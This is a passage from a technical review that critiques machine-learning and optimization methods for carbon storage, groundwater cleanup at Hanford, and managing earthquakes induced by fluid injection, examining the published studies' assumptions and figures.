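The most important limitation is that all 800 retraining steps took place in a simulator that already contained the leak. A real site could never supply those steps, because they amount to 1,600 years of operation. Before retraining, engineers would have to notice the leak, work out where it was and how fast gas was escaping, and add it to their simulator. This is history matching, which training a policy in advance was supposed to avoid. If they put the leak in the wrong place, the program would learn to manage a leak that differs from the real one.

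The penalty has the same requirement, because the simulator has to report the gas saturation in the leaking region. The finished policy needs only well readings, so the operator would not have to measure that saturation in the field. But someone has to know which region to mark before training starts. Fotias and Gaganis list unknown faults as a subject for future work.

The altered conditions also appear to apply from the start of each run. A real operator might discover a leak in year 15, when millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide are already in the ground and fewer options remain.

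The leak scores are hard to interpret as safety results because they combine income from storage with the leak penalty. The best variant scored 10.6, compared with about 19.6 for a good policy in the unaltered reservoir. The nine-point difference could be because the policy cut injection sharply, because gas kept reaching the leak, or both. Fotias and Gaganis do not report how many tonnes escaped.

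Every run ends after 40 years of injection, so gas that escapes in year 41 does not reduce the reward. Discounting would at least give a late leak some weight. A policy could earn a full score while sending the plume towards a fault that it would reach ten years after the run ends. One remedy would be to simulate the centuries after injection and subtract any later leakage from the final reward, much as Wang, Corso and colleagues did when choosing well locations.

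The method could still be useful once engineers have diagnosed a problem, because running 40 simulations is practical and a new policy might be ready within days. But the conventional loop could start from the same diagnosis. A fair test would give both methods the same altered simulator and the same 40 runs, then measure how much gas escaped under each.

### Pumping out brine to lower the pressure

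Pumping out brine during injection lowers the pressure, but the brine is expensive to treat, and pumping too hard can draw carbon dioxide into the brine wells.

Chen, Gildin and Kompantsev (2024), in *Optimization of Pressure Management Strategies for Geological CO2 Sequestration*, used reinforcement learning to balance these effects. Their simulated aquifer had four injection wells and five brine wells, and the program adjusted the wells every 100 days for 2,000 days. It trained only on a surrogate for the full simulator, which predicted that the final plan would make a profit of $27.7 million. When they ran the same plan in the full simulator, it lost $10.3 million.

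Chen and colleagues take this as further proof that the surrogate carries over well. They compare the result with a case in which arbitrary well settings lost $4,329 million, mostly because gas came up the brine wells. An error of $38 million is small next to that loss, but it matters to an operator deciding whether to go ahead, because the surrogate predicted a profit for a project that would lose money.

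The dollar figures are doubtful. If the published injection limits are daily rates, four wells running at full rate for 2,000 days would store about 420,000 tonnes. At the stated margin of $40 a tonne, that would earn roughly $17 million, which is less than the predicted profit even before subtracting the cost of treating brine. At least one of the published inputs or results must be wrong.

The chosen plan was cautious. It kept pressure in the brine wells high, which limits how much they draw in, and ran most injection wells slowly. This greatly reduced the amount of gas coming back up.

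The 2024 study by Wang and colleagues makes a better comparison. One well injected gas for 20 years while four others pumped out brine, and the program chose 100 settings in all. In the full simulator, its plan earned $173.6 million, which was 13.8% more than a standard evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies and combines its best plans, and 5.8% more than a search that also used a surrogate.

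The rock was fully known in that test, so the program was in effect producing a fixed schedule. The test shows that reinforcement learning can be a good search method, but not that it can adapt to surprises. The surrogate also overestimated the profit of both plans that Wang and colleagues checked, by 3.7% and 5.7% of the predicted values, which is expected when a search selects for the highest prediction.

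They then trained a policy on 1,600 simulated aquifers and tested it on 20 new ones. It earned 9.9% more than random schedules on average, but it received full maps of the rock in each new aquifer, and no operator has such maps. Without the maps, its advantage over random schedules, which are easy to beat, fell to 2.7%.

Neither study limited the pressure in the rock. They restricted well settings and rewarded profit, so a plan could score well while raising the pressure on a nearby fault. Both groups suggest adding such limits in later work.

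### Several companies in one formation

Companies that inject into the same formation can interfere with one another long before their plumes meet, because pressure spreads faster than the carbon dioxide. When one company injects, its neighbours can safely add less pressure of their own.

Chen and Hosseini (2025), in *Optimal CO2 storage management considering safety constraints in multi-stakeholder multi-site CCS projects*, simulated three companies in a made-up basin 44 kilometres long. Each company adjusts its wells every year for 20 years. It sees only its own readings, but its neighbours' injection affects those readings through the pressure they share.

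During training, each company's critic also uses data on what the other companies are doing. A second critic estimates how often the company will exceed its pressure limit. If violations are too frequent, the program increases the weight of the penalty until the policy avoids them.

Companies that cooperate receive their combined profit as a reward, while the others receive only their own. Chen and Hosseini tried every possible alliance. The profits are in millions of dollars:

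| Companies cooperating | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,758 | 3,621 | 3,563 | 8,942 |
| A and B | 2,316 | 4,563 | 3,624 | 10,503 |
| A and C | 2,300 | 3,597 | 4,557 | 10,454 |
| B and C | 1,808 | 4,750 | 4,766 | 11,324 |
| All three | 2,367 | 4,876 | 4,948 | 12,191 |

Full cooperation earned 36% more than full competition. In both cases the policies kept the pressure at the injection wells below the fracturing pressure, so the extra money came from using the available room better.

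Chen and Hosseini conclude that an alliance of two companies puts the third at a disadvantage. The third company does earn less than it would by joining, but it earns about the same as when nobody cooperates. The two partners gain mainly because they stop interfering with each other.

The full alliance also looks stable, since on these figures no company or pair has a financial reason to leave. B and C together earn $9,516 million without A and $9,824 million when A joins, and the other two pairs also earn more with the third company included. However, A has only a weak reason to expand a pair to all three companies, since this adds at most $67 million to its profit.

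These numbers depend on how well the competing policies learned. Each policy trains while its rivals keep changing, which makes learning harder, so some of the loss attributed to competition may come from the training method. The setup also assumes that rival companies would let a shared program train on all their data, which they might refuse to do.

Chen and Hosseini also ran a conventional search for compromises between the three profits. Its most balanced plan earned $11,464 million in total, about 6% less than the cooperative policies. The comparison favours the learned policies because only they were optimised for total profit.

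The safety limits deserve more scrutiny than the profits. Company A may raise the pressure to 98% of the level that would fracture the rock, while B and C have to stop at 85%. Chen and Hosseini present this as a difference in risk tolerance, but in a connected formation the consequences of A's choice also fall on B and C. A's 2% margin also has to cover any error in the surrogate model used to train the policies.

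The penalty applies only at the injection wells. Pressure is normally highest there, so this is a reasonable guard against fracturing the rock, but a fault between two companies' areas may slip at a much lower pressure. Injection by all three companies could together raise the pressure enough to make the fault slip, even if each company stayed within its own limit. Chen and Hosseini say their method could include other limits, such as the extent of the plume or signs of leakage. For a shared formation, pressure limits at known faults and legacy wells would be good first additions, with every company's injection counting towards them.

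## Cleaning up and managing groundwater

Groundwater cleanup has a long record of what happened after engineers committed to a plan, which carbon storage still lacks. Operators have run a large pump-and-treat system at the Hanford Site in Washington State since 2012, and its managers already expect the original plan to miss its target. Researchers are building two planning tools for the site that use machine learning.

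### Solvent under a plutonium site

Hanford made plutonium for nuclear weapons, and its plants discharged carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent, into the ground along with other waste. According to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2006), some of the solvent sank more than 70 metres to the water table and then at least 60 metres further. The Hanford Advisory Board's *Final Meeting Summary* (2008) gives the extra cancer risk from drinking the untreated water as 200 in 10,000.

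*ZP-1 Operable Unit Case Study* (Amrhein, 2022), written for the US Department of Energy, gives a cleanup level of 3.4 micrograms per litre and reports concentrations in the plume up to 1,000 times higher. In 2022, 33 of the system's 68 wells pumped water out of the plume. The other 35 put treated water back around its most concentrated part, which helps to keep the contamination from spreading.

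*Navigating the Path to an End State* (Carter, 2025) reports that the system treated 2.8 billion litres of water and removed 2,922 kilograms of carbon tetrachloride in 2013. In 2023 it treated 4.8 billion litres and removed 1,119 kilograms. The average concentration in the extracted water therefore fell from about 1,030 to 235 micrograms per litre. This is a good sign for the aquifer, but removing each kilogram took more than four times as much pumping in 2023 as in 2013. The area where concentrations exceeded the cleanup level hardly changed between 2013 (20 square kilometres) and 2022 (19), then dropped to 15 square kilometres in 2023.

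### A half-life that was far too short

The 2008 plan called for 25 years of pumping to remove 95% of the contamination, followed by 100 years in which natural processes would finish the job. One of those processes is hydrolysis, a slow reaction with water that breaks carbon tetrachloride down. If its half-life is *H* years, the share left after *t* years is

2^(−t/H)

According to Amrhein, the study behind the plan estimated the half-life of carbon tetrachloride at between 41 and 290 years. A later six-year study estimated it at 630 years. *The Evolution of the Pump and Treat Remedy for Carbon Tetrachloride* (Ruskauff, 2021) reports that the solvent decays more than ten times more slowly than the 2008 design assumed. The design could therefore have used 41 years, about one-fifteenth of 630, but not 290.

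The last column below shows how far the pumps would have to lower the concentration for decay alone to bring it to 3.4 within the next century:

| Half-life | Left after 100 years | Pumps could stop at (micrograms per litre) |
|---|---|---|
| 41 years (low end of the original range) | 18% | 18 |
| 290 years (high end of the original range) | 79% | 4.3 |
| 400 years | 84% | 4.0 |
| 630 years (later measurement) | 90% | 3.8 |

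With the longest half-life, almost all of the cleanup has to come from pumping. Dilution also lowers concentrations as the plume spreads, so in practice pumping could stop at somewhat higher concentrations.

The 630-year half-life accounts only for hydrolysis. In *Carbon Tetrachloride* (2019), Bagwell, Johnson and colleagues find signs that microbes are also breaking down the solvent in pockets of silt and clay with little oxygen. They think this could bring the half-life for the whole aquifer below 400 years, but probably not to 100 or less.

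The original estimate was wrong partly because chemists had extrapolated it from high temperatures. At 16 °C, the temperature of Hanford's groundwater, a half-life of 630 years means that only 0.7% of the solvent breaks down in six years, which is very hard to measure. Chemists can heat the reaction to speed it up, but to calculate the rate at 16 °C they then need to know exactly how sensitive it is to temperature. If they measured at 70 °C, for example, an error of 10 kilojoules per mole in the activation energy (the number that describes this sensitivity) would make the half-life at 16 °C wrong by a factor of about two.

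The table suggests that a planner could have allowed for this, even though 630 years lies outside the original range. At 290 years, the upper end of that range, 79% of the untreated solvent would remain after a century, which is nearly as bad. A planner that considered the whole range would have seen that the plan depended on fast decay.

PNNL's 2006 account already listed the decay rate, porosity and sorption (how strongly the solvent sticks to the sediment) among the parameters that most influence predictions. The US Department of Energy's *Description of Modeling Analyses* (2009) sets out six simulations of carbon tetrachloride for the detailed design. They combine different values for porosity and sorption with two starting maps of the plume, but none of the listed alternatives uses a different decay rate.

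Testing the decay constant in a laboratory was a much better way to find the error than monitoring the plume for another decade. After ten years without pumping, about 16% of the solvent would have decayed if the half-life were 41 years, and about 1% if it were 630 years. That difference is easy to miss when nobody knows the total amount of solvent to within 15% and the pumps are also removing some of it.

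Another problem, besides the half-life, was that drilling found more solvent than expected, with 25% of it below a layer of mud instead of the assumed 12%. Carter now calls it "highly unlikely" that carbon tetrachloride will reach the cleanup level on the original timetable. One scenario in Ruskauff's modelling would require 55 years of pumping, about 100 more wells and a complete rebuild of the treatment plant. The time needed varies by decades across other plausible versions of the plume and the groundwater flow.

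Still, this kind of failure is easier to correct than a leaking carbon store, because the managers can add wells. They have added 14 extraction wells since 2019.

### Choosing where and when to drill

PNNL's *Web-Based Tools for Data-Informed Remedy Optimization* (2025) describes two programs that could help decide where those wells go. PTOLEMY screens possible sites, and OPTIMA searches for complete drilling and pumping schedules.

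PTOLEMY uses a convolutional neural network, which looks for patterns by passing small filters over a three-dimensional map of the ground. It estimates the probability that an extraction well at each location would remove more than a set amount of contaminant over several years, and maps the results. *Leveraging Data-Driven Approaches for Performance-Based Management of Pump-and-Treat Remedies* (2024), by Demirkanli, Song and colleagues, describes an earlier version that relied on the site's geology and the performance of existing wells from 2012 to 2023. The 2025 version trains on detailed simulations, which can supply far more examples than 38 existing extraction wells, but the network will also learn any mistakes in the simulator.

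OPTIMA combines a surrogate with an evolutionary search called NSGA-II. The search works roughly like this:

1. It creates a varied set of plans, each specifying which wells run, where and when. In the Hanford demonstration, the first plans put new wells mostly where contamination was high.
2. The surrogate predicts how the plume would respond to each plan.
3. The search favours plans that no other plan beats on every goal at once. Among equals, it prefers those that differ most from their neighbours.
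4. It mixes parts of the surviving plans, makes some random changes and returns to step 2 with the new set.

The result is a group of plans that make different trade-offs, for example between cleanup time and the amount of solvent recovered. At Hanford this is more useful than a single best plan, because managers need a good alternative when a proposed well site is unusable. Every new well needs radiological, ecological and cultural surveys, and old infrastructure blocks some locations. *200 West Pump and Treat Operations and RPO (Remedial Process Optimization) Implementation* (Neshem, 2025) describes staff walking the ground to check whether the "ideal" sites from modelling are usable.

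### A surrogate that predicts one year at a time

OPTIMA's surrogate is a U-Net, which works on maps. Wells are only points on a map, so in *Integrating Analytical Solutions and U-Net Model for Predicting Groundwater Contaminant Plumes* (2025), Song, Demirkanli and colleagues first turn them into a map of water levels with the Thiem equation, a formula from 1906:

h = h₀ − (Q / 2πT) ln(r / r₀)

Here *h* is the water level at distance *r* from the well, and *h*₀ is the level at a reference distance *r*₀. *Q* is the injection rate, which is negative when the well pumps water out, and *T* measures how easily water flows through the aquifer. The equation assumes uniform rock, so the map is approximate. The network learns from simulations how the plume moves in more realistic ground.

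The U-Net takes this map and the current plume, shrinks them in stages to pick out broad patterns, then enlarges them again. Direct links between matching stages restore the fine detail. The network outputs the predicted plume one year later, which becomes the input for the following year.

Each year's errors therefore carry over into the next. In *Computational Tools for Supporting Pump-and-Treat Optimization at the Hanford Site* (2025), Song, Demirkanli and colleagues report that over 12 years the typical error for carbon tetrachloride grew from 0.28 to 1.61 micrograms per litre, almost half the cleanup level of 3.4. An error that size hardly matters in the middle of the plume, where concentrations are in the hundreds, but it could easily change whether water near the edge is judged clean.

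The average may also understate the errors inside the plume, where they matter. The model covers about 66 square kilometres, and the plume covers 15 to 20. If the average includes all the clean cells, the typical error inside the plume could be about twice the average.

So this surrogate is probably accurate enough to rank layouts of wells by how much solvent they remove, but not to predict when the cleanup will be finished. It is much more accurate for technetium-99, a radioactive contaminant at the same site. Its error after 12 years is 0.76 picocuries per litre, against a limit of 900.

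Each step takes 0.6 seconds on one processor core, while the simulator takes three to five minutes on eight cores. Song and colleagues call this a speed-up of more than 1,000 times. If both times are for one simulated year, that is correct for total processor time, but the wait is only 300 to 500 times shorter.

*A multiple surrogate simulation-optimization framework for designing pump-and-treat systems* (2026) compared five types of surrogate for pump-and-treat planning. A deep neural network was the most accurate overall across 200 test cases, but no type was best in every case. A search that used all five found a plan that left 17.5% of the contaminant in the ground, compared with 19.2% to 21.7% for the other results. The improvement over the best of those is modest, but it supports using several surrogates instead of one.

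### What "years saved" means

The Hanford demonstration ran the search with two goals and two treatment capacities. The baseline kept the existing wells and a capacity of 3,400 gallons a minute (about 18.5 million litres a day) until 2038. In the higher-capacity scenario, the limit rose to 4,500 gallons a minute in 2026.

| Goal of the search | Capacity (gallons a minute) | New wells | Years of pumping saved |
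|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest pumping time | 3,400 | 7 | 2 |
| Shortest pumping time | 4,500 | 17 | 6 |
| Most solvent recovered | 3,400 | 11 | 1 |
| Most solvent recovered | 4,500 | 13 | 5 |

The search looked for the date when each plan would match the baseline plan's 2038 concentration, measured at the 95th percentile (the level that 95% of the plume is below). That concentration is not the cleanup level, and the managers already expect the baseline plan to fall short of its goals. A "saved" year therefore means only that the plume reaches that concentration a year sooner, and the site may still need decades of pumping afterward.

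The choice of goal also changes the result. At the lower capacity, aiming to recover the most solvent took four more wells and saved one year less than the other goal. This is a reason for caution with PTOLEMY, which ranks sites by the solvent they would yield. It could direct the search away from wells that recover less solvent but clean up a difficult part of the plume.

The baseline is also rather weak. It assumes that nobody adds or moves a well until 2038, but Hanford's engineers already add and move wells using ordinary modelling and sampling data. A fairer test would compare OPTIMA's plans with theirs at the same capacity and with the same number of new wells. No run in the demonstration raises capacity without an optimized well network, so it is unclear how much of the six-year saving comes from the search and how much from treating more water.

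Another reason not to credit the neural network with these savings is that Demirkanli and colleagues presented identical figures in May 2024, using a simplified physics model, when the U-Net was still under development. The figures are evidence that searching over well layouts can help, but they don't show that a search using the U-Net finds equally good plans. Rechecking the plans from a U-Net search in the physics model would show whether it does.

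As of November 2025, PNNL described OPTIMA as under active development and "not yet fully released". The laboratory recommends treating OPTIMA's plans as candidates for more detailed verification, which seems right. The published accounts do not connect any well drilled at Hanford to either tool.

### When pumping harder backfires

Hanford offers one direct comparison between a model and the real aquifer. The site's main simulator, a physics model, was history-matched over 1943 to 2022. It predicted that 2,411 kilograms of carbon tetrachloride would be extracted in 2025 (Budge, 2025, *200 West Remedial Process Optimization Success through Effective Toolset Application*). The plant's operators estimated about 2,027, so the prediction was 19% too high. A correction factor lowered it to 1,966, which is 3% too low.

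That is a reasonable result for a complicated site, and the correction is useful for planning next year's work. But a correction factor does not show which part of the model is wrong, so it may not be accurate when the wells move or the water level changes.

The additional pumping is lowering the water table, which leaves some of the solvent behind in soil that used to be underwater. When the pumps stop, the water may rise and pick up the solvent again, so concentrations could rebound after the cleanup appears to be over.

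Budge describes simulations of two ways to reduce this risk. One switches two wells from extraction to injection, and the other varies the pumping rates in the middle of the plume. OPTIMA's published search could not have found either plan, because it gave each well a single operating period and a fixed rate. Its objectives also covered only the pumping period, so they did not reward avoiding the rebound. In *OPTIMA* (2025), Song, Demirkanli and colleagues include limiting the fall in groundwater levels among the tool's possible objectives, which should help. Simulating the decades after pumping stops would address the problem more directly.

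### Planning to learn

OPTIMA produces a schedule, and engineers can run it again when new data arrive. Unlike a POMDP planner, it assigns no value to learning, so it would never recommend testing the half-life or installing a deep monitoring well, because neither removes solvent.

Yizheng Wang, who also led the carbon storage study on well placement, applied this approach to groundwater management. Wang's thesis, *A beautiful marriage between POMDPs and subsurface applications* (Wang, 2023), reports that a POMDP planner did better than both conventional optimization and a hand-written rule. This is the expected result when all the methods use the same model and have enough computing time. The comparison is much less informative about a case like Hanford's, where the model contains a badly wrong constant.

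### Compaction and seawater

Pumping too much can also damage an aquifer that was clean to begin with. One form of damage is the compaction of clay layers. It depends on the past as well as the present, because clay compacts permanently only when the water pressure inside it falls below its previous minimum. A standard approximation for the eventual loss of thickness is

permanent compaction = S × b × (h_min − h)

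where *S* describes how compressible the clay is, *b* is its total thickness, *h_min* is the lowest past water level and *h* is the new, lower one. With 100 metres of clay and *S* at 0.0005 per metre, a drop of 20 metres below the old minimum would eventually lower the ground by one metre. The same drop above the old minimum might lower it by a centimetre or two, and most of that would reverse when the water came back.

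A planner therefore needs the aquifer's lowest past water level in its state. Otherwise, it can't tell apart two aquifers with the same water level today, even if the level could safely drop another 20 metres in one but not the other.

The damage is also slow to appear. The time that a clay layer of thickness *d* takes to complete about 93% of its compaction, if water can drain from both faces, is roughly

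S(d/2)² / K

where *K* is the clay's permeability to water. For a 10-metre layer with *K* at one millionth of a metre a day, this is 34 years. Doubling the thickness makes it 137 years.

Seawater is the other danger near a coast. Fresh water floats on denser salt water, and in a simple aquifer at rest, the fresh water extends about 40 metres below sea level for every metre the water table stands above sea level. So lowering the water table by one metre can eventually raise the salt water by about 40 metres. Adding a little over 1% seawater to fresh water is enough to push chloride above the common drinking-water guideline of 250 milligrams per litre. Fresh water can flush the salt out, but this may take decades or longer, particularly where salt has entered clay.

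Learned planners have a practical advantage with both problems because wells measure water levels directly, whereas a carbon storage operator has no equally direct measurement of a future leak. Engineers can, for example, require a planner to keep water levels from falling below their past minimum and check every day that it does. The rule is not perfect, because thick clay may still be adjusting to a drop from years ago, but it prevents most new damage without anyone having to wait for the ground to sink.

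*Groundwater Management under Uncertain Seasonal Recharge* treats pumping as a POMDP in which the planner chooses among four rates without knowing how much rain will fall in the coming months. The reward depends on the volume pumped and the depth to water, with a fixed penalty while the water table is below a critical depth. This is a sensible start for modelling a temporary shortage, but it suits compaction badly because the penalty ends when the water recovers, even though the clay stays compacted. The penalty is also the same whether the water table falls one metre or 20 metres past the limit. Penalising each new record low would better reflect the physics of compaction.

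For seawater intrusion, researchers have often paired surrogate models with evolutionary search, as in OPTIMA, to find pumping rates that keep salt out of simulated wells. Field trials of learned planners are hard to find for either problem.

A study of the heavily pumped aquifer under Mexico City suggests how much such a planner would depend on its model. Mautner, Foglia and Herman (2022), in *Coupled effects of observation and parameter uncertainty on urban groundwater infrastructure decisions*, compared four options: repairing leaky pipes, building basins that let water soak into the ground, injecting treated wastewater, and changing nothing. They simulated each option with 100,000 combinations of 33 uncertain parameters, selected the 5% that best fitted the measured water levels, and repeated the selection with different groups of monitoring wells.

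The uncertain parameters and the choice of monitoring wells each affected the results more than the choice between the four options did. Together, they changed the ranking of the options more than either did alone. The parameters that determined how closely a model fitted the measurements were not always the ones that determined which option looked best, so a model that fitted past water levels closely could still lead to bad advice. A planner that optimizes pumping in one closely fitted model could therefore recommend a different plan if engineers had fitted the model to data from other wells. Running the search across many fitted models would show whether the recommendation depends on the choice of wells.

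## Induced earthquakes, geothermal wells and nuclear waste repositories

An operator who injects fluid into deep rock often sees small earthquakes within days. This feedback comes sooner than it does from a carbon store or a contaminated aquifer, while the designers of a nuclear waste repository will never find out whether it worked.

### How pressure makes a fault slip

Rising fluid pressure weakens the friction that holds a fault in place. The fault slips when

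τ > μ(σ − p)

where τ is the stress pushing the sides past each other, σ is the stress pressing them together, *p* is the fluid pressure and μ is the friction coefficient, often about 0.6. With σ at 60 megapascals and *p* at 35, the fault can resist 15 megapascals. If τ is already 14.5, raising the fluid pressure by about 0.8 megapascals makes it slip.

Hill, Weingarten and colleagues (2024) note in *Mitigation and optimization of induced seismicity using physics-based forecasting* that stress changes just above those caused by the Earth's tides (0.001 to 0.01 megapascals) can trigger earthquakes on some faults. Most of the energy released in a large induced earthquake was stored in the rock before drilling, so a modest injection can trigger a large one.

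### Why the largest earthquake may come after shut-in

After shut-in, when the well is closed at the end of an injection, pressure near the well falls, but the fluid keeps spreading, so pressure on more distant faults can still be rising. The change takes roughly four times as long to reach a fault twice as far away. *Post-injection normal closure of fractures as a mechanism for induced seismicity* (2017) proposes that fractures opened by the injection can also cause earthquakes as they close and squeeze their fluid outwards. Each earthquake also shifts stress onto nearby faults.

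At all five of these sites, the largest earthquake came after injection had stopped or paused:

| Site | Largest earthquake | Time after injection stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Berlín, El Salvador (geothermal, 2003) | 4.4 | 2 weeks |
| Basel, Switzerland (geothermal, 2006) | 3.4 | 5 hours |
| Castor, Spain (gas storage, 2013) | 4.2 | 15 days |
| Pohang, South Korea (geothermal, 2017) | 5.5 | 2 months |
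| Vendenheim, France (geothermal, 2021) | 3.9 | More than 6 months |

The operator at Basel planned to inject water for 21 days in December 2006 but stopped after six because of earthquakes (Kiraly-Proag, 2016, *Validating induced seismicity forecast models*). A magnitude 3.4 earthquake followed on 8 December. It mostly cracked plaster, but damage claims came to about 6 million Swiss francs. Three more earthquakes of magnitude 3 or above had occurred by February 2007, and the local government later ended the project for good.

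The Pohang earthquake of 15 November 2017 injured dozens of people and forced more than 1,700 into emergency housing. Ellsworth, Giardini and colleagues (2019) found in *Triggering of the Pohang, Korea, Earthquake (Mw 5.5)* that high-pressure injection into one of two geothermal wells had activated an unmapped fault. In Stanford University's *Lessons from Pohang*, Ellsworth says that small earthquakes continued for weeks after the operators stopped or reduced pumping, and kept getting bigger. He thinks the operators should have recognized this as a warning.

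Because these cases are notorious, they exaggerate how often the largest earthquake comes after injection stops. Schultz, Ellsworth and Beroza (2022), in *Statistical bounds on how induced seismicity stops*, examined about 80 injection sequences and found that on average 77% of the earthquakes came during injection and 23% after. If an earthquake's size does not depend on when it happens, as they assume, the chance that the largest comes after injection stops also averages 23%. The real figure may be lower, since scientists tend to publish the unusual cases.

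Shapiro, Kim and Ree (2021), in *Magnitude and nucleation time of the 2017 Pohang Earthquake*, give a physical reason for late earthquakes. The disturbed region grows with the square root of time, even after shut-in, and a larger region is more likely to touch a large fault. Across published cases, the largest magnitude rises by about one unit for each tenfold increase in the time since injection began. They expect the danger after shut-in to last about as long as the injection did. This is a rough guide, since six days of injection at Basel led to magnitude 3 earthquakes about two months later.

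### Traffic-light rules

Many operators follow a traffic-light rule. They keep injecting as planned while earthquakes stay small (green), adjust the injection if the earthquakes grow (amber), and stop if one passes a set magnitude (red).

Earthquakes can continue after injection stops, which is the weakness of schemes that rely on halting it. *Earthquake hazard and risk analysis for natural and induced seismicity* describes what may be the first documented scheme of this kind, at Berlín in El Salvador. The scheme never called for a halt during injection, but a magnitude 4.4 earthquake struck two weeks after the second round ended. At Castor, operators stopped injecting gas three days after a magnitude 3.2 earthquake. *Temporal evolution of a seismic sequence induced by a gas injection* reports that a magnitude 4.2 earthquake followed on 1 October.

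The red light therefore has to come on well below the magnitude that would do damage. Under Schultz and colleagues' assumptions, the chance that a later earthquake exceeds the red-light magnitude by at least *x* is

R × 10^(−bx) / (1 + R × 10^(−bx))

Here *R* is the number of earthquakes after shut-in divided by the number before. The *b*-value describes how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get larger, and is usually near 1, which means they become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. At the average site *R* is 0.3, so the chance of an earthquake after shut-in exceeding the red-light magnitude by one unit is about 3%, and the chance of exceeding it by 1.5 units is about 1%. An operator who wants no more than a 1% chance of a magnitude 4 after stopping would have to stop at magnitude 2.5. If as many earthquakes came after shut-in as before, the margin for the same 1% chance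 would have to be two units.

Such a cautious rule would stop many harmless projects, because lowering the magnitude limit by one unit makes the earthquakes that trigger it about ten times as common. A magnitude limit also does not account for where the earthquakes occur. At Pohang, the operators had a traffic-light scheme and a deliberately gentle injection schedule in August 2017, three months before the earthquake.

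### Replacing the magnitude limit with a probability

A probabilistic traffic light stops injection when the forecast chance of a damaging earthquake passes a limit. This is a chance constraint, updated after each small earthquake. *Statistical analysis of the induced Basel 2006 earthquake sequence* (Bachmann, Wiemer and colleagues, 2011) proposed this kind of monitoring.

Shapiro and colleagues give a compact version. After injecting a volume *V*, in cubic metres, the chance of an earthquake of magnitude *M* or more is

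1 − exp(−V × 10^(Σ − bM))

The seismogenic index Σ describes how many earthquakes the site produces per cubic metre injected. The operator re-estimates Σ and *b* during injection and always uses the highest Σ and the lowest *b* seen so far. The estimated risk can therefore never fall, which is a sensible precaution. This estimate also serves as an upper estimate of the risk if injection stops now.

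The probability is very sensitive to both Σ and *b*. Shapiro and colleagues put Σ at Pohang between −2 and −1. For 10,000 cubic metres of water, the chance of a magnitude 5.5 earthquake is 0.03% with Σ at −2 and *b* at 1, but 13% with Σ at −1 and *b* at 0.7. They conclude that a significant probability of the Pohang earthquake was predictable. This may be right, but they did the calculation after the earthquake, when they knew which magnitude to use.

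*Hierarchical Bayesian modeling of fluid-induced seismicity* (Broccardo, Mignan and colleagues, 2017) treats these site properties as uncertain and updates the estimates by Bayes' rule, much as a POMDP planner updates its belief. In the model, the earthquake rate is proportional to the injection rate and decays exponentially after shut-in. The initial estimates come from only six earlier earthquake sequences. The same volume of water would produce about 300 times as many earthquakes at the most sensitive of those sites as at the least sensitive, so a forecast made before drilling is very imprecise.

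They report accurate short-term forecasts for Basel, but Basel seems to be one of the six sequences used to set the starting estimates, which would make the test easier.

The decay after shut-in is more worrying. The average decay time in the six sequences was between half an hour and 14 days. Even at 14 days, the expected rate would fall by a factor of about 500,000 in six months, so the model would give an earthquake like Vendenheim's a probability near zero. A planner that used this forecast would be overconfident that waiting would remove the danger.

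### Choosing where to inject

A forecast becomes more useful when it can guide the injection plan. Hill and colleagues did this for 29 wastewater wells in the Raton Basin, on the border of Colorado and New Mexico, where a magnitude 5.3 earthquake struck in 2011. They used physics and statistics, with no machine learning:

1. A simulator calculates how a short pulse of injection at each well changes the stress about seven kilometres down over the next five years.
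2. The equations are linear, so adding up scaled copies of these responses gives the effect of any injection schedule.
3. A map of the seismogenic index, based on past earthquakes, shows how sensitive each area is. One unit higher means ten times as many earthquakes for the same change in stress.
4. A standard optimization method, linear programming, searches for the best monthly rates within limits on stress.

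In this model, the number of earthquakes rises with the square of the rate at which stress increases. If two wells close together double that rate in one area, they cause four times as many earthquakes there as one well would, but if they are far apart, they cause only twice as many in total. The optimized plans therefore spread out the busiest wells and move injection towards less sensitive areas.

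The table gives the forecast chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more between 2022 and 2027, with the average number that this chance implies:

| Injection plan | Chance | Average number |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the May 2022 rates | 75% | 1.39 |
| Same total volume, optimized | 71% | 1.24 |
| Stop all injection | 30–35% | 0.36–0.43 |
| Keep the rates, leaving out earlier injection | 80% | 1.61 |
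| Same volume, optimized, leaving out earlier injection | 58% | 0.87 |

Optimization cuts the expected number of these earthquakes by only 11%, because decades of earlier injection are still raising the stress. Without that history, the cut would be 46%. The 58% should be compared with 80%, not with the 75% that Hill and colleagues use, so they understate what optimizing from the start could achieve. Another of their plans uses only 12 of the 29 wells and injects about 6% more water than the current rates would, at about the same risk.

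The plan moves risk as well as reducing it. In the centre of the basin, it cuts the chance of a magnitude 4 earthquake within seven kilometres from nearly 20% to below 2%. In parts of the northeast, it leaves that chance at 10%, and people there may not see the plan as an improvement.

Where nobody has recorded earthquakes, the seismogenic index is interpolated from other areas, so a search for low values could send water to places that seem safe only because nobody has tested them. The plan also leaves out mapped faults, and Hill and colleagues list adding them as future work.

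With the map calibrated on data up to July 2016, their underlying forecast matched the rate of earthquakes over the next four years well. This is some evidence for the forecast under the injection that took place, but only weak evidence about a rearranged set of wells.

### Forecasting the next 15 seconds

*Deep learning forecasts the spatiotemporal evolution of fluid-induced microearthquakes* (Chung, Manga and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained on data from a 2018 field experiment in South Dakota. The experiment was 1.5 kilometres underground, in a block of rock only 10 to 20 metres across. The researchers trained the network on one fluid injection of about an hour, tuned its settings on a second and tested it on a third.

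It receives the flow rate, the pressure and the earthquakes so far. It predicts the number of earthquakes, a running total of their logged size, and how far the cloud of earthquakes extends from the well:

| Quantity in the test injection | R² at 15 seconds | R² at 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of earthquakes | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Running total of size | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Distance containing half of the earthquakes | 0.99 | 0.40 |
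| Distance containing 95% of them | 0.97 | 0.54 |

The 30-second version is unsafe for judging how far the fractures have spread. By the end of the test, 95% of the earthquakes lay within 15.2 metres of the injection point, but the network predicted 7.6 metres.

The high scores at 15 seconds are also weak evidence that the network forecasts well, because running totals are easy to predict over short periods. If a count climbs steadily for an hour, repeating the latest value for the next 30 seconds scores above 0.999. Chung and colleagues do not report this comparison, so it is unclear whether the network does better than repeating the latest value.

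Although an operator could cut the flow within 15 seconds, the larger problem is that the earthquakes that matter most may come days or months later. Chung and colleagues cite a delay of more than six months at Vendenheim. They suggest retraining the network on larger sites, where sensors would be much sparser.

### A learned geothermal controller that ignores earthquakes

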